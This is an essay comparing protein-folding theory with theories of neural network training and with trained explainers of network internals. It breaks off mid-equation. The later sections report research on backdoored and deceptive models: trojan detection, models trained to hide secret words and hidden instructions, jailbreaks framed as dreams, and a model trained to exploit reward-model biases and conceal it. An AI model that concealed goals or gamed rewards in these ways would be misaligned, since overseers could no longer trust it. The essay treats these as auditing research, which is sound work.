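The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise.

Training noise is only loosely like temperature. Huang and Deng explain that it varies with direction and with the current weights, so a network need not settle into a Boltzmann distribution as a protein does. Barriers also matter less. Barrier height determines how quickly a molecule changes conformation, but *Physics-Inspired Interpretability Of Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that this idea has no direct meaning in machine learning, where nobody needs one trained solution to turn into another.

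Of the matches between protein folding and neural networks, the one between a native structure and a learned mechanism is the weakest. A native structure is a set of coordinates that experimenters can measure and CASP assessors can use to score predictions. A mechanism is a description of how a network computes its outputs, for example which features of an image it detects and how it combines them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such descriptions, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanism.

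### Loss surfaces as spin glasses

*The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known attempt to apply the physics of disordered magnets to training. It considers networks of rectified linear units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes the input value multiplied by every weight along the way, or zero if any unit on the path outputs zero.

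If the network has H layers of weights, every term in the sum multiplies H weights. The energy of a spherical spin glass has the same form:

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) × Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) × w(i₁) × … × w(i_H)

Each X is a random number that stays fixed, like the interactions between spins. The w's are Λ distinct weights whose squares average 1, and Λ grows with the size of the network.

Deriving this formula from a real network requires several assumptions. Choromanska and colleagues gave each path its own independent random input, although in a real network one input feeds many paths. They assumed that every path is equally likely to be active, whatever the input. They also assumed that a small set of distinct weights, spread evenly across the connections, could replace the full set with little loss of accuracy.

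Known results about spin glasses then apply to the critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. A critical point is a local minimum if the loss rises in all directions around it, and a saddle if the loss falls in some. For large Λ, the total number of critical points grows roughly as e^(Λ × ½ ln(H−1)), but only about e^(Λ × [½ ln(H−1) − (H−2)/H]) of them lie in a band just above the lowest possible loss. With H = 3 and Λ = 1,000, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ critical points, and only about half a million are in the band.

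Nearly all the critical points above the band are saddles with many downhill directions, so a large network should rarely get stuck at a high loss. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that all the minima in the band are about equally good. Finding the lowest one would take exponentially long, as it does for a random protein chain below its glass temperature. This would keep a protein from folding, but a network doesn't need the lowest minimum if almost any low one will do. In this model, training succeeds because many minima are acceptable, whereas a protein folds because its landscape slopes towards a single one.

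To test these ideas, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on small images of digits, with 25 to 500 units in a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output). Small networks often ended in poor minima, but results became more similar as the networks grew. The correlation between a network's loss on the training images and its loss on new images fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500, so searching for the lowest training loss would bring little benefit in large networks.

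The experiments support the conclusion more than they support the theory behind it. One assumption passed a test, since networks whose weights could take only three values lost less than 2.5 per cent in accuracy. But the experiments used networks with one hidden layer, for which H = 2, and the formulas above give no exponential growth in the number of critical points in that case. The experiments therefore could not test the claim about a crowded band of minima.

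A deeper problem is that the random inputs contain no information about the task. In the derivation, the correct answers either drop out or become part of a constant. The model resembles the random energy model before a native structure is added, so it can describe a typical landscape but cannot represent what a network learns from particular data.

Choromanska and colleagues called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic". Baskerville, Keating and colleagues called them "very strong" in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), which extended the analysis beyond rectified linear units. Huang and Deng say the assumptions remain unverified for practical networks. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work uses spin-glass-like functions as a manageable setting for studying gradient descent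 and no longer derives explicit links between networks and spin glasses.

Studies of training over time also found limits to the analogy. *Comparing Dynamics* (2018) reports that training slows down because more and more directions become flat, not because the network must climb over barriers. Only networks with too few weights for their task showed typical glassy behaviour. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, trained networks on digits and small photographs with a simulated temperature. Unlike in a glass, the networks' relaxation time stayed finite at every temperature above zero. At low temperatures, the networks did show some glass-like behaviour, including ageing, in which a system changes more slowly the longer it has been running. Large networks may therefore have no glass temperature in the sense that applies to proteins.

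### Mapping the minima of small networks

Chemists have also studied loss landscapes directly with tools they developed for molecules. In *Perspective*, Ballard, Das, the Cambridge chemist David Wales and colleagues (2017) searched for local minima and the lowest passes between them. They then drew each landscape as a tree, in which every branch ends at a minimum and two branches join at the height of the lowest pass between them.

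Their smallest networks predicted which of four stable arrangements a cluster of three atoms would settle into. They found 162 minima with three hidden units and 19,045 with six. Similarly, the number of minima for a molecule grows exponentially with its number of atoms.

In related tests on the same cluster, no other minimum predicted new cases significantly better than the one with the lowest training loss. This seems to conflict with Choromanska and colleagues' warning that the lowest minimum often overfits, but these networks had little room to overfit because they had fewer than 50 parameters and were trained on 5,000 examples.

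A larger network, with 10 hidden units and roughly 8,000 weights, learned to recognise digits from 1,000 images. Ballard and colleagues found 142 minima, all in a narrow range of loss, and the tree had the shape of a single funnel. On average, two minima were about three passes apart. The minima misclassified between 13.3 and 16.2 per cent of 10,000 new images, so by this measure they were nearly equivalent.

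The minima differed much more in which images they misclassified. For each pair of minima, Ballard and colleagues measured the share of images that only one of them classified correctly. If two minima each get 15 per cent wrong, this share can be anything from 0 to 30 per cent. The minima fell into distinct groups that made similar mistakes. All had been trained on the same images, so the differences came only from their starting weights. Ballard and colleagues suggest that such a small network can't store everything in the training images, and that each group of solutions keeps different information.

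The error rate is close to what landscape theory calls self-averaging, meaning that it varies little from one network of this type to another, but the list of mistakes does vary. A statistical theory might predict that these networks will get about 15 per cent of images wrong, but not which ones. The single funnel also differs from a protein's, because the solutions at its bottom do not all behave alike.

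Progress down such a funnel is also harder to measure. For proteins, Q counts the native contacts in a conformation. The weights of two networks can't be compared as easily, because relabelling the hidden units changes the list of weights but not the output. With the tanh function that Ballard and colleagues describe, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the output unchanged. Every solution for a network with 10 hidden units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent versions. Ballard and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure of distance would have to account for these symmetries.

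Verpoort, Lee and Wales later tried to explain why training deep networks produces useful models without a rigorous search for the lowest loss, in *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks* (2020).

### Valleys instead of a single bottom

In large networks, separate training runs often reach solutions in one connected valley. This is called mode connectivity, and Huang and Deng describe the evidence for it. A straight line between two solutions usually crosses a region of high loss, but a curved path can keep the loss low all the way.

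A small example shows how extra weights can remove a barrier. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a × b, and the correct multiplier is 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². Both a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 are solutions. Any path between them passes through a point where a or b is zero, and the loss there is 1.

With a second unit, the multiplier becomes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Suppose a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the second unit's weights are zero. We can gradually lower a₁ and b₁ to zero while raising a₂ and b₂ to 1, then lower a₁ and b₁ to −1 while returning a₂ and b₂ to zero. If we keep the multiplier at 1 throughout, the loss stays at zero.

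Huang and Deng cite Nguyen's proof of a much more general result. In sufficiently large networks with activations such as rectified linear units, the weights with a loss below any chosen level form one connected region that extends to infinity. All the lowest-loss solutions therefore lie in a single valley.

Ballard and colleagues may have found separate minima partly because they added a penalty for large weights. In the example with one unit, the solutions a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 have the same loss, but a penalty on a² + b² is smaller for the first. Such a penalty can turn a flat valley floor into separate low points. It also prevents the valley from extending to infinity, so Nguyen's result can't apply unchanged.

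Training may not be able to move freely along a connected valley of zero-loss solutions. According to *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*, gradient-based training that starts at one zero-loss point may be unable to reach the solution in the valley with the smallest weights.

Low loss reveals much less about a network's mechanism than low energy reveals about a folded protein's shape, because a folded protein occupies only a narrow family of conformations. Some movements along the low-loss valley only rescale the network's weights, but others may change how it responds to inputs outside its training data. Even a complete theory of how training reaches the valley would not identify which of these solutions a particular network had found.

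### The case for learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and propose calling it learning mechanics. They want a mathematical theory that starts from the rules of training and predicts properties of the training process, the network's internal representations, its final weights and its performance. It would mostly describe aggregate statistics and typical behaviour rather than individual weights. They compare such a theory to the gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which works well for real quantities of gas.

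Their evidence includes simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, infinitely large networks that are easier to analyse, and regularities that appear across different architectures and kinds of data. One of the clearest examples concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction. If the loss along that direction is ½sw², where s is the sharpness, one training step changes the weight from w to

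w × (1 − ηs)

The weight moves towards the minimum if ηs is less than 2. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.02, training therefore becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 100.

In experiments with three architectures that used the whole training set at each step, sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability. The loss is not exactly quadratic, and when the weights begin to oscillate, its higher-order terms push them back towards less curved regions.

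Predicting where sharpness levels off requires only the learning rate, with nothing fitted to the results, which makes it a stronger kind of success than many in protein folding. The prediction also covers a whole class of networks, since those with the same learning rate should level off at about the same sharpness even if they have learned different things. There is still no quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

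### Transferring learning rates from narrow to wide networks

Learning-rate transfer is a more practical success. Choosing a good learning rate usually takes many trial runs, which require a lot of computation for a large network. If theory can predict how the best rate changes with width, the number of units in each hidden layer, engineers can do the trials on a narrow network and use the result on a wide one.

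A simplified network with one input, n hidden units and one output shows what has to be kept constant. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight wᵢ of about size 1, and the output is the sum of the hidden values, each multiplied by an output weight aᵢ. For an input of 1, the output is Σ aᵢwᵢ. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output.

In the standard setup, the output weights start as random values of size about 1/√n, which keeps the initial output at about size 1. A training step with learning rate η changes each aᵢ by −ηgwᵢ. These n changes all move the output in the same direction, so together they change it by about −ηgn. A network 100 times wider therefore needs a learning rate about 100 times smaller to move its output by the same amount.

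Reducing the learning rate in this way also means that the hidden layer of a very wide network would hardly change. Each hidden weight changes by about ηgaᵢ per step, which is now proportional to n^(−3/2). If g and the adjustable part of the learning rate are both about 1, the change is about 0.001 for n = 100 and 0.000001 for n = 10,000. Simon and colleagues call this "lazy" training. The network can still fit its data by making tiny changes to many weights, but it doesn't learn new internal features.

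The alternative is to start the output weights at about 1/n and use a learning rate of η₀/n for them and η₀n for the hidden weights. A step then changes each hidden weight by about η₀g, and each layer's changes move the output by about η₀g. None of these amounts depends on the width n, so a value of η₀ that works for a narrow network should also work for a wide one.

The full version of this method, the Maximal Update Parameterization (μP), gives such rules for networks with many layers. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Yang and colleagues on transformers of different widths, trained on text from Wikipedia. The best learning rate fell as the networks became wider with the standard setup, but stayed nearly constant with μP.

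The inputs to μP are the architecture, the training algorithm and a learning rate found by trial on a smaller network, normally with the same kind of data. Theory supplies the powers of n, but not η₀. Muñoz and Eaton's folding-rate calculation similarly combined a general theory with measured inputs and fitted constants. The measurements for μP are much easier to get, because they only require training a small network, whereas Muñoz and Eaton needed the native structure of each protein.

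The theory also doesn't fully explain why the method works so well. It is exact only at infinite width, while the width of real networks is much smaller than the number of training examples. The method's success depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as width grows, and Simon and colleagues say that researchers have only begun to explain this.

Learning-rate transfer is an ensemble prediction about how to train a family of networks well. The prediction is the same whether a network learns grammar, chess or a mistake in its training data.

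### Limits that its supporters acknowledge

Simon and colleagues describe two limits that closely resemble those of landscape theory. One concerns scaling laws, in which a network's loss on new data falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data or the computation used. The exponent matters a great deal to anyone planning a large training run. If the loss is proportional to D^(−α), where D is the amount of data, ten times as much data reduces it by about 21 per cent when α is 0.1 and 37 per cent when α is 0.2.

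No theory can yet reliably predict these exponents for realistic networks, so researchers fit them to earlier runs. Proposed explanations include the structure of the data, the way networks pack many features into limited space, and details of the architecture and training algorithm. Protein theorists were in a similar position on how folding time depends on chain length. Several formulas fitted the measured times almost equally well once researchers had adjusted their constants. Simon and colleagues treat predicting the exponents as the decisive test of any theory of scaling laws.

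The other, more basic limit is that learning mechanics will be, in their words, "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". For example, a theory stated in terms of sharpness, width and average loss has no variable for "cat", and nobody knows how to write down a mathematical function that tells cats from dogs using the pixels of an image, which is why people train networks to do it.

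They therefore expect learning mechanics to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, as physics does with biology. Theorists could test assumptions that interpretability researchers often make, such as that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, and could explain how mechanisms form during training. Interpretability researchers could identify phenomena for the theory to explain. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the question of what a particular network has learned to interpretability.

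### Where the parallel fails

Networks are much easier to study than proteins. Landscape theorists had to estimate ruggedness from experiments on partly folded proteins, and the forces in their simulations were approximate. Simon and colleagues emphasise that in deep learning the architecture, the data, the loss and the exact update rule are available. Researchers can record every weight and activation, change one setting and rerun the training.

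Neural networks avoid the main obstacles to predicting protein structures from physics. Errors in the energy function have no counterpart, because a computer calculates the loss directly, and training produces the final weights, so no separate method is needed to find them. But knowing the final state of a network helps less than knowing the final state of a protein. Biologists could often see from a native structure where other molecules bind or how an enzyme works. A network's weights are the closest equivalent to a protein's atomic coordinates, but researchers still lack a readable description of them.

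Landscape theorists could expect minimal frustration because natural selection acts on a protein's landscape before any one chain folds. In neural networks, training corresponds to folding and selects weights for low loss, but no known process selects networks for a smooth, funnel-shaped landscape in the same way.

There are some partial candidates for a counterpart to evolution in neural network training. *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes* reports that training an image-recognition network moves its weights into a smoother basin than the surrounding region. Larger learning rates also steer training towards less curved regions. But these effects only influence where in a landscape the weights end up. Engineers change the landscape itself when they abandon architectures that train badly and keep features such as shortcuts between layers. This trial and error is probably the closest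 counterpart to evolution, although no study here shows that it produces anything like minimal frustration.

The data could also help explain why training goes smoothly. Simon and colleagues cite a theorem that no learning method can generalise on completely arbitrary data, so networks must exploit structure that natural data sets share. Perhaps natural examples mostly pull the weights in compatible directions, much as most native contacts in a protein fit together. This is only an inference, and a theory would need a measure of conflict between examples that predicts how easily a network trains.

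These differences affect how much each theory's successes can explain. Minimal frustration gave landscape theorists a reason to expect one structure to dominate, so they could build models of specific proteins around it. Neural network theorists can't yet assume that training favours one mechanism. Different networks often develop similar internal representations, which might eventually justify that assumption, but Simon and colleagues caution that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

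### Replies to sceptics

Some sceptics argue that if a theory of deep learning were possible, decades of research would have produced one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that researchers now have many more systems to experiment on, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. This is a good answer to the claim that no theory is possible, but a weaker one to doubts about what kind of theory will emerge, because more time and experiments could improve ensemble predictions without producing specific ones.

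Another objection is that theorists can analyse only networks far simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of complete language models will take a long time, but argue that theories of small parts are already useful. Learning-rate transfer supports their argument because it helps engineers train models that nobody can explain as a whole.

Proponents of learning mechanics argue that deep learning needs study at several levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology, and reject the view that only a model's high-level behaviour matters. Of these levels, learning mechanics is the furthest from questions about a model's abilities, personality or goals.

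The most important objection is that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both, and suggest that if the internal structure of networks mainly reflects the structure of their data, studying networks may ultimately mean studying data. In that case a theory of training could explain little about a particular network without a description of its training data, just as theories of folding rates needed the native structure. Simon and colleagues list finding such a description as an open problem. They hope a small set of statistics will be enough, because models often seem to learn from only a few.

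The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do, so there is no point in people building a theory. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone. They add that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow, unless they trust those systems to oversee themselves.

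## Could a model be trained to explain neural networks?

Researchers have trained models to explain other neural networks, but none of these models has done for networks what AlphaFold did for proteins. A counterpart to AlphaFold would take the weights or activations of a given network and return a correct description of what that network computes. Models that take weights as input have so far worked on tiny networks that researchers built from known programs. Models that take activations as input work on large language models, but their answers are often vague or wrong.

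A network's weights determine its output for every possible input, so a description based on them would cover everything the network can do. A description based on activations covers only what the network was computing for one input. AlphaFold's task is closer to describing a network from its weights, because an amino acid sequence largely determines the protein's structure.

### Turning weights into programs

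A model that learns to describe weights needs examples of weights paired with correct descriptions. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, point out that only a few such pairs exist, so they started with descriptions and produced weights to match.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) had made this possible with a compiler that turns readable programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose functions correspond to the parts of a transformer. For example, a program that counts how often each letter occurs in the input needs little more than two functions. For each position, Select marks all the positions that hold the same letter, and SelectorWidth counts the marks. Lindner and colleagues wanted to test interpretability methods on networks whose programs were known, since nobody usually knows what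 program a trained transformer has learned.

Thurnherr and Riesen generated random RASP programs by repeatedly picking a function and filling its inputs from earlier steps. They compiled the programs into networks and discarded any that failed to run or compile, which left about 533,000 pairs of programs and networks. The programs had 5 to 12 lines, and the networks had 8 to 42 weight matrices. The researchers then trained a transformer, adapted from a speech-to-text system, to write a network's program from its weight matrices.

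On 1,000 new programs, this decompiler reproduced the original program exactly in 26 per cent of cases and wrote a program that gave the same outputs in 73 per cent. The higher figure is fairer, because different programs can do the same thing. For instance, taking the absolute value of a count has the same effect as replacing negative values with zero, since counts are never negative.

Even so, the test was probably too easy, because the same random generator produced the training and test programs. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 5 per cent were exact copies of others, and about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as another program on 1,000 inputs. Many test programs therefore probably had an equivalent in the training data, like a CASP target with a close relative in the Protein Data Bank.

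A bigger problem is that compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Compiled weights are mostly zeros, whereas gradient descent produces dense, irregular weights. The decompiler also had about 1,000 times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled. At that ratio, explaining a language model with 8 billion weights would take a model with 8 trillion. Thurnherr and Riesen also admit that a person can need several minutes to work out what one of these short programs does.

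*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* describes how Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained "meta-models", which take another network's weights as input. Some wrote RASP code from networks compiled with Tracr. Others detected trojans in image networks. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Whether a network contains one is a yes-or-no question, which is much easier to pose and score than a request for a full description. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest narrowing decompilers to tasks like this. *Inverse Tracr* also trains meta-models to recover code from compiled networks, and outlines steps towards doing so for any transformer.

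Another approach is to train networks that are easy to convert into programs. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) modifies the transformer so that an automatic procedure can turn the trained model into readable code. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a similarly restricted design. This approach is more like designing a protein with a known structure than predicting the structure of a natural one. It avoids the problem of explaining dense weights, but it can't explain a network already trained in the ordinary way.

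### Asking questions about activations

For large language models, researchers have instead trained explainers on activations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations.

In 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains one language model to answer questions about another's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes each training example as a triplet of activations, a question and an answer. The researchers give the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and record its activations. A question might be about the assistant's tone, and the answer follows from the instruction. A commercial language model writes all the text, so nobody has to interpret activations by hand. The survey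 lists the method's ability to generalise as an open problem.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a more varied set of about a million examples in *Activation Oracles*. They kept LatentQA's questions and added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In about 600,000 of the examples, the oracle had to produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after a stretch of text, given only the activations for that stretch. These examples need no labels, so ordinary text can supply any number of them.

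The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. To give it an activation vector v, the researchers add the vector to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The bars denote a vector's length. Rescaling makes the added vector exactly as long as h, so activations from different layers have comparable effects.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. One test used 20 versions of a language model, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, the target model decoded hidden instructions and followed them without revealing them. The oracle scored 59 per cent, and the best earlier method scored 52. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models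 modified in this way, so they had to generalise beyond their training. On three of four tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including methods that only question the target model.

The oracles did worse at recovering planted facts. The researchers taught models the tastes and origins of 100 fictional people, then gave the oracles activations from a prompt containing only a name. Oracles for three open models answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, against 5 per cent without oracle training. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The activations may not contain the facts clearly, since the modified models answered over 80 per cent of open questions about these people correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no versions.

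With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, making the training data more varied by mixing in the text-prediction task improved most scores. Training on the full million examples did better still. This is the most encouraging parallel with AlphaFold, because it suggests that larger and better training sets could improve the explainers without a new theory.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) added a step that lets people inspect the basis of an answer. An encoder reduces the activations for each token to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a decoder answers questions using only those concepts. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't pick concepts to suit a particular answer. Huang and colleagues trained both parts together on passages of web text, each cut into three segments of 16 tokens. The target model read the first two segments, and the decoder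 predicted the third from the concepts found in the second. They then trained the decoder further on questions about what the target model assumes about its users.

One test used jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model give harmful instructions it normally refuses. When the request was presented as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action in 50 per cent of cases, while every other method did so in less than 30 per cent. For a different trick, removing the concept step more than tripled the score, so this step can lose important information. In another test, the target model received the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked directly about shortcuts, it tended to invent a clever mathematical trick, whereas explainers that read its activations tended to report the hint.

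### Fluent but wrong answers

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released oracles on models without planted behaviours. While a language model worked through problems in writing, they asked an oracle what the model was uncertain about or considering. Another language model classified 49.4 per cent of the answers as generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any mathematical problem. More specific answers were often wrong. During a problem about arranging plates, the oracle's answer referred to arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". When the model was about to answer an arithmetic question, the oracle kept giving the numbers 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

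Even a correct answer might not come from the model's internal state. Oracles train mostly on reconstructing nearby text, so they can often recover the text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. An oracle is also a language model, so it can answer from its own knowledge. In tests with politically sensitive facts, one oracle did as well or better without any activations.

Jakkli and colleagues controlled for text inversion by giving the target model either a complete problem or one with key information missing, and inserting identical text at the point where they recorded the activations. An oracle that could detect the model's confusion should have answered differently for the two versions, but it gave the same classification in 53 of 54 comparisons. It reported missing information in 59 per cent of cases where nothing was missing, and it correctly identified what was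 missing at most once.

These tests were small, and Jakkli and colleagues accept that they may have used the oracles badly. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found two ways tests can understate an oracle's ability. Some oracles usually answer "No" whatever the question. On one test for sycophancy, which means bending an answer to please the user, an oracle was right only 50 per cent of the time, but its AUROC, based on how strongly it favoured "Yes", was 0.83. Oracles also do better with activations from many tokens than from few. The bias towards "No" can't fully explain the earlier failure, however, because Jakkli and colleagues had measured AUROC on their own sycophancy task and got only 0.55 to 0.60.

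Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. They argue that the activations often don't contain the answers to LatentQA's questions, which teaches an oracle to guess. To make new questions, they had another model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the later part. The oracle received activations only from the earlier part. They used activations from five layers, text written by the target model, and a stronger injection. Together these changes raised the average chance-adjusted score on AObench, their own set of tests, from 0.244 to 0.435. They report that the oracles still often make things up.

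An oracle's own confidence is a poor guide to which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested oracles that were correct on 17 to 65 per cent of samples, and gives an example in which an oracle reported 100 per cent confidence in both of its answers. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 repeated samples was the best guide. Bauer and colleagues saw a similar effect on the secret-word task, where keeping only the answers on which at least 8 of 10 samples agreed raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent but left answers for only 19.4 per cent of cases.

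### Descriptions without questions

A question can suggest its own answer, so Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained explainers that receive no question. One model turns an activation h into a short text, and another uses only that text to reconstruct the activation as ĥ. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

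FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always returns the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by another language model, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training, which rewarded texts that led to better reconstructions, raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

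This score does not reward true statements. As it rose, the explanations became more informative on several tests, but the share of false claims about the input text stayed roughly flat. The explanations were more reliable about general themes than about details. For example, one correctly said that a text was about Korean historical records but also named a source the text did not mention.

The explanations have still led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the responses. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the search could have found no such prompts.

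### An archive of solved cases

Nothing like the Protein Data Bank exists for trained networks. Researchers have worked out individual mechanisms by hand, such as how the small language model GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence, but each explanation covers only a small part of one network.

Compiled networks are a substitute whose complete explanations are known. *TracrBench* uses language models to write more of the programs that are compiled into networks, since writing them by hand is slow. But training only on compiled networks is like training AlphaFold only on designed proteins that resemble no natural ones.

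Networks with planted behaviours look more like real ones, because researchers make them by modifying an ordinary trained model. But the researchers know the correct explanation only for the modification, not for the rest of the network. Karvonen and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the extra training so that the planted behaviour would not leave an unnaturally obvious mark. For some planted secrets, these conversations made up as much as 90 per cent of the extra training. The team still cautions that normal training changes a model in richer ways than their single planted behaviours do.

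When Jakkli and colleagues slightly shifted a model's activations towards pirate talk, the oracle detected the shift before it was visible in the model's text. They suggest that planting a behaviour may also add a constant shift to the activations. If so, an oracle could be good at noticing these shifts but poor at reading the model's ordinary computation, which would explain why the same oracles did well on planted secrets and badly on normal reasoning.

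Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated investigator a model deliberately trained to exploit known biases in how an AI system scores answers, and to conceal this. With explanations of the model's activations, the investigator could find the root cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the model that wrote the explanations began as a copy of the modified model, so its weights already contained the planted knowledge. The same would be true in a real audit, so the result is still useful. It may depend, though, on the modified model having been trained on documents that describe its flaw, as this one was.

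### An agreed format for the answer

Every predicted protein structure is a list of coordinates, which anyone can compare with coordinates measured by experiment. Models trained to explain neural networks produce programs, sentences, lists of concepts or yes-or-no answers. Software can score the programs and yes-or-no answers, but programs are available only for tiny networks, and each yes-or-no answer covers only one property.

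Free-text explanations have to be graded by a judge, usually another language model. Bauer and colleagues found these judges noisy, and some of their measurements changed with the wording of the question. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings shifted oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent either way. A network can also have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail, and without an agreed definition of a mechanism, there is no agreed way to choose which one an explainer should give.

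The fraction of variance explained can be computed without a judge, so it is the closest equivalent to the GDT score used at CASP. But it measures how much information a text carries about an activation, and it rose during training while the rate of false claims hardly changed. By contrast, a protein model's GDT improves only when its atoms move closer to their true positions.

### A blind contest

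AObench is the closest thing to a shared test for these explainers. Bauer and colleagues call it the first comprehensive one, but also a work in progress. It isn't blind, because its tasks are public and the same team built both the tests and the improved oracles.

Investigations of planted behaviours come closer to CASP, because the investigator doesn't know the answer in advance. Organisers of a similar contest could release modified networks, collect explanations for three weeks and then reveal the modifications. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes a related approach, scoring interpretability methods on tasks kept out of their training so that researchers could use the scores to steadily improve the methods.

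Ordinary networks would be harder to use in such a contest, because no experimenter has a correct explanation to check entries against. The contest would have to score explanations by what they predict, such as which new images a network will misclassify. An explanation could then score well while describing the wrong mechanism. This proposal is an inference from how CASP works.

Independent replication is also less advanced. RoseTTAFold's developers came close to matching AlphaFold 2 with only an outline of its method, but *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports failing to reproduce LatentQA even with its released code and trained model. The paper rightly draws no conclusion about the method, since the fault could lie in the release.

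### A second source of evidence

Like AlphaFold with its alignments, explainers have plenty of unlabelled data, because researchers can run a language model on any text and record its activations. Oracles, concept decoders and autoencoders all train on this data. But an explainer trained to predict nearby text mainly learns what text an activation came from, and the most important questions are about what the language model does with that text. Coevolution was more directly useful because natural selection acted on the protein structures that researchers wanted to predict.

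Related networks might be a closer counterpart to related proteins. Karvonen and colleagues used a simple version of this idea. They subtracted a model's activations from those of a copy that had received extra training, on the same prompt, and gave the difference to an oracle. An automated investigator with the oracle could identify the subject of the extra training, such as risky financial advice, about as well as one with a specialised method.

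Comparing networks trained separately from different starting weights would be harder. The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so the units of two networks don't line up the way columns in a protein alignment do. The networks may also solve the same task by different mechanisms, whereas related proteins usually share a fold. It is an open question whether families of networks contain anything like a coevolution signal, and none of the explainers above was trained on such families.

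### Is an unexplained explainer any use?

A learned explainer is itself a large network that nobody understands. One objection is that if researchers can't trust a language model's account of its own reasoning, they have little reason to trust a second model's account of the first. Karvonen and colleagues concede that oracles give answers without exposing a mechanism, and so add little to knowledge of how models work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an explainer might infer things the activation does not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given explanation.

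Concept decoders reduce this problem a little. When Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. For 48 of 50 requests, a concept related to legal matters was among the most active. But the automatically generated description of that concept also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the match is loose. A concept can also be active without causing the refusal.

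A better reply is that researchers can test an explanation without understanding the explainer, by changing the target network and observing what happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it". At the end of the line, the explanation suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", and changed related words to match. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction in which to push the model:

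h → h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

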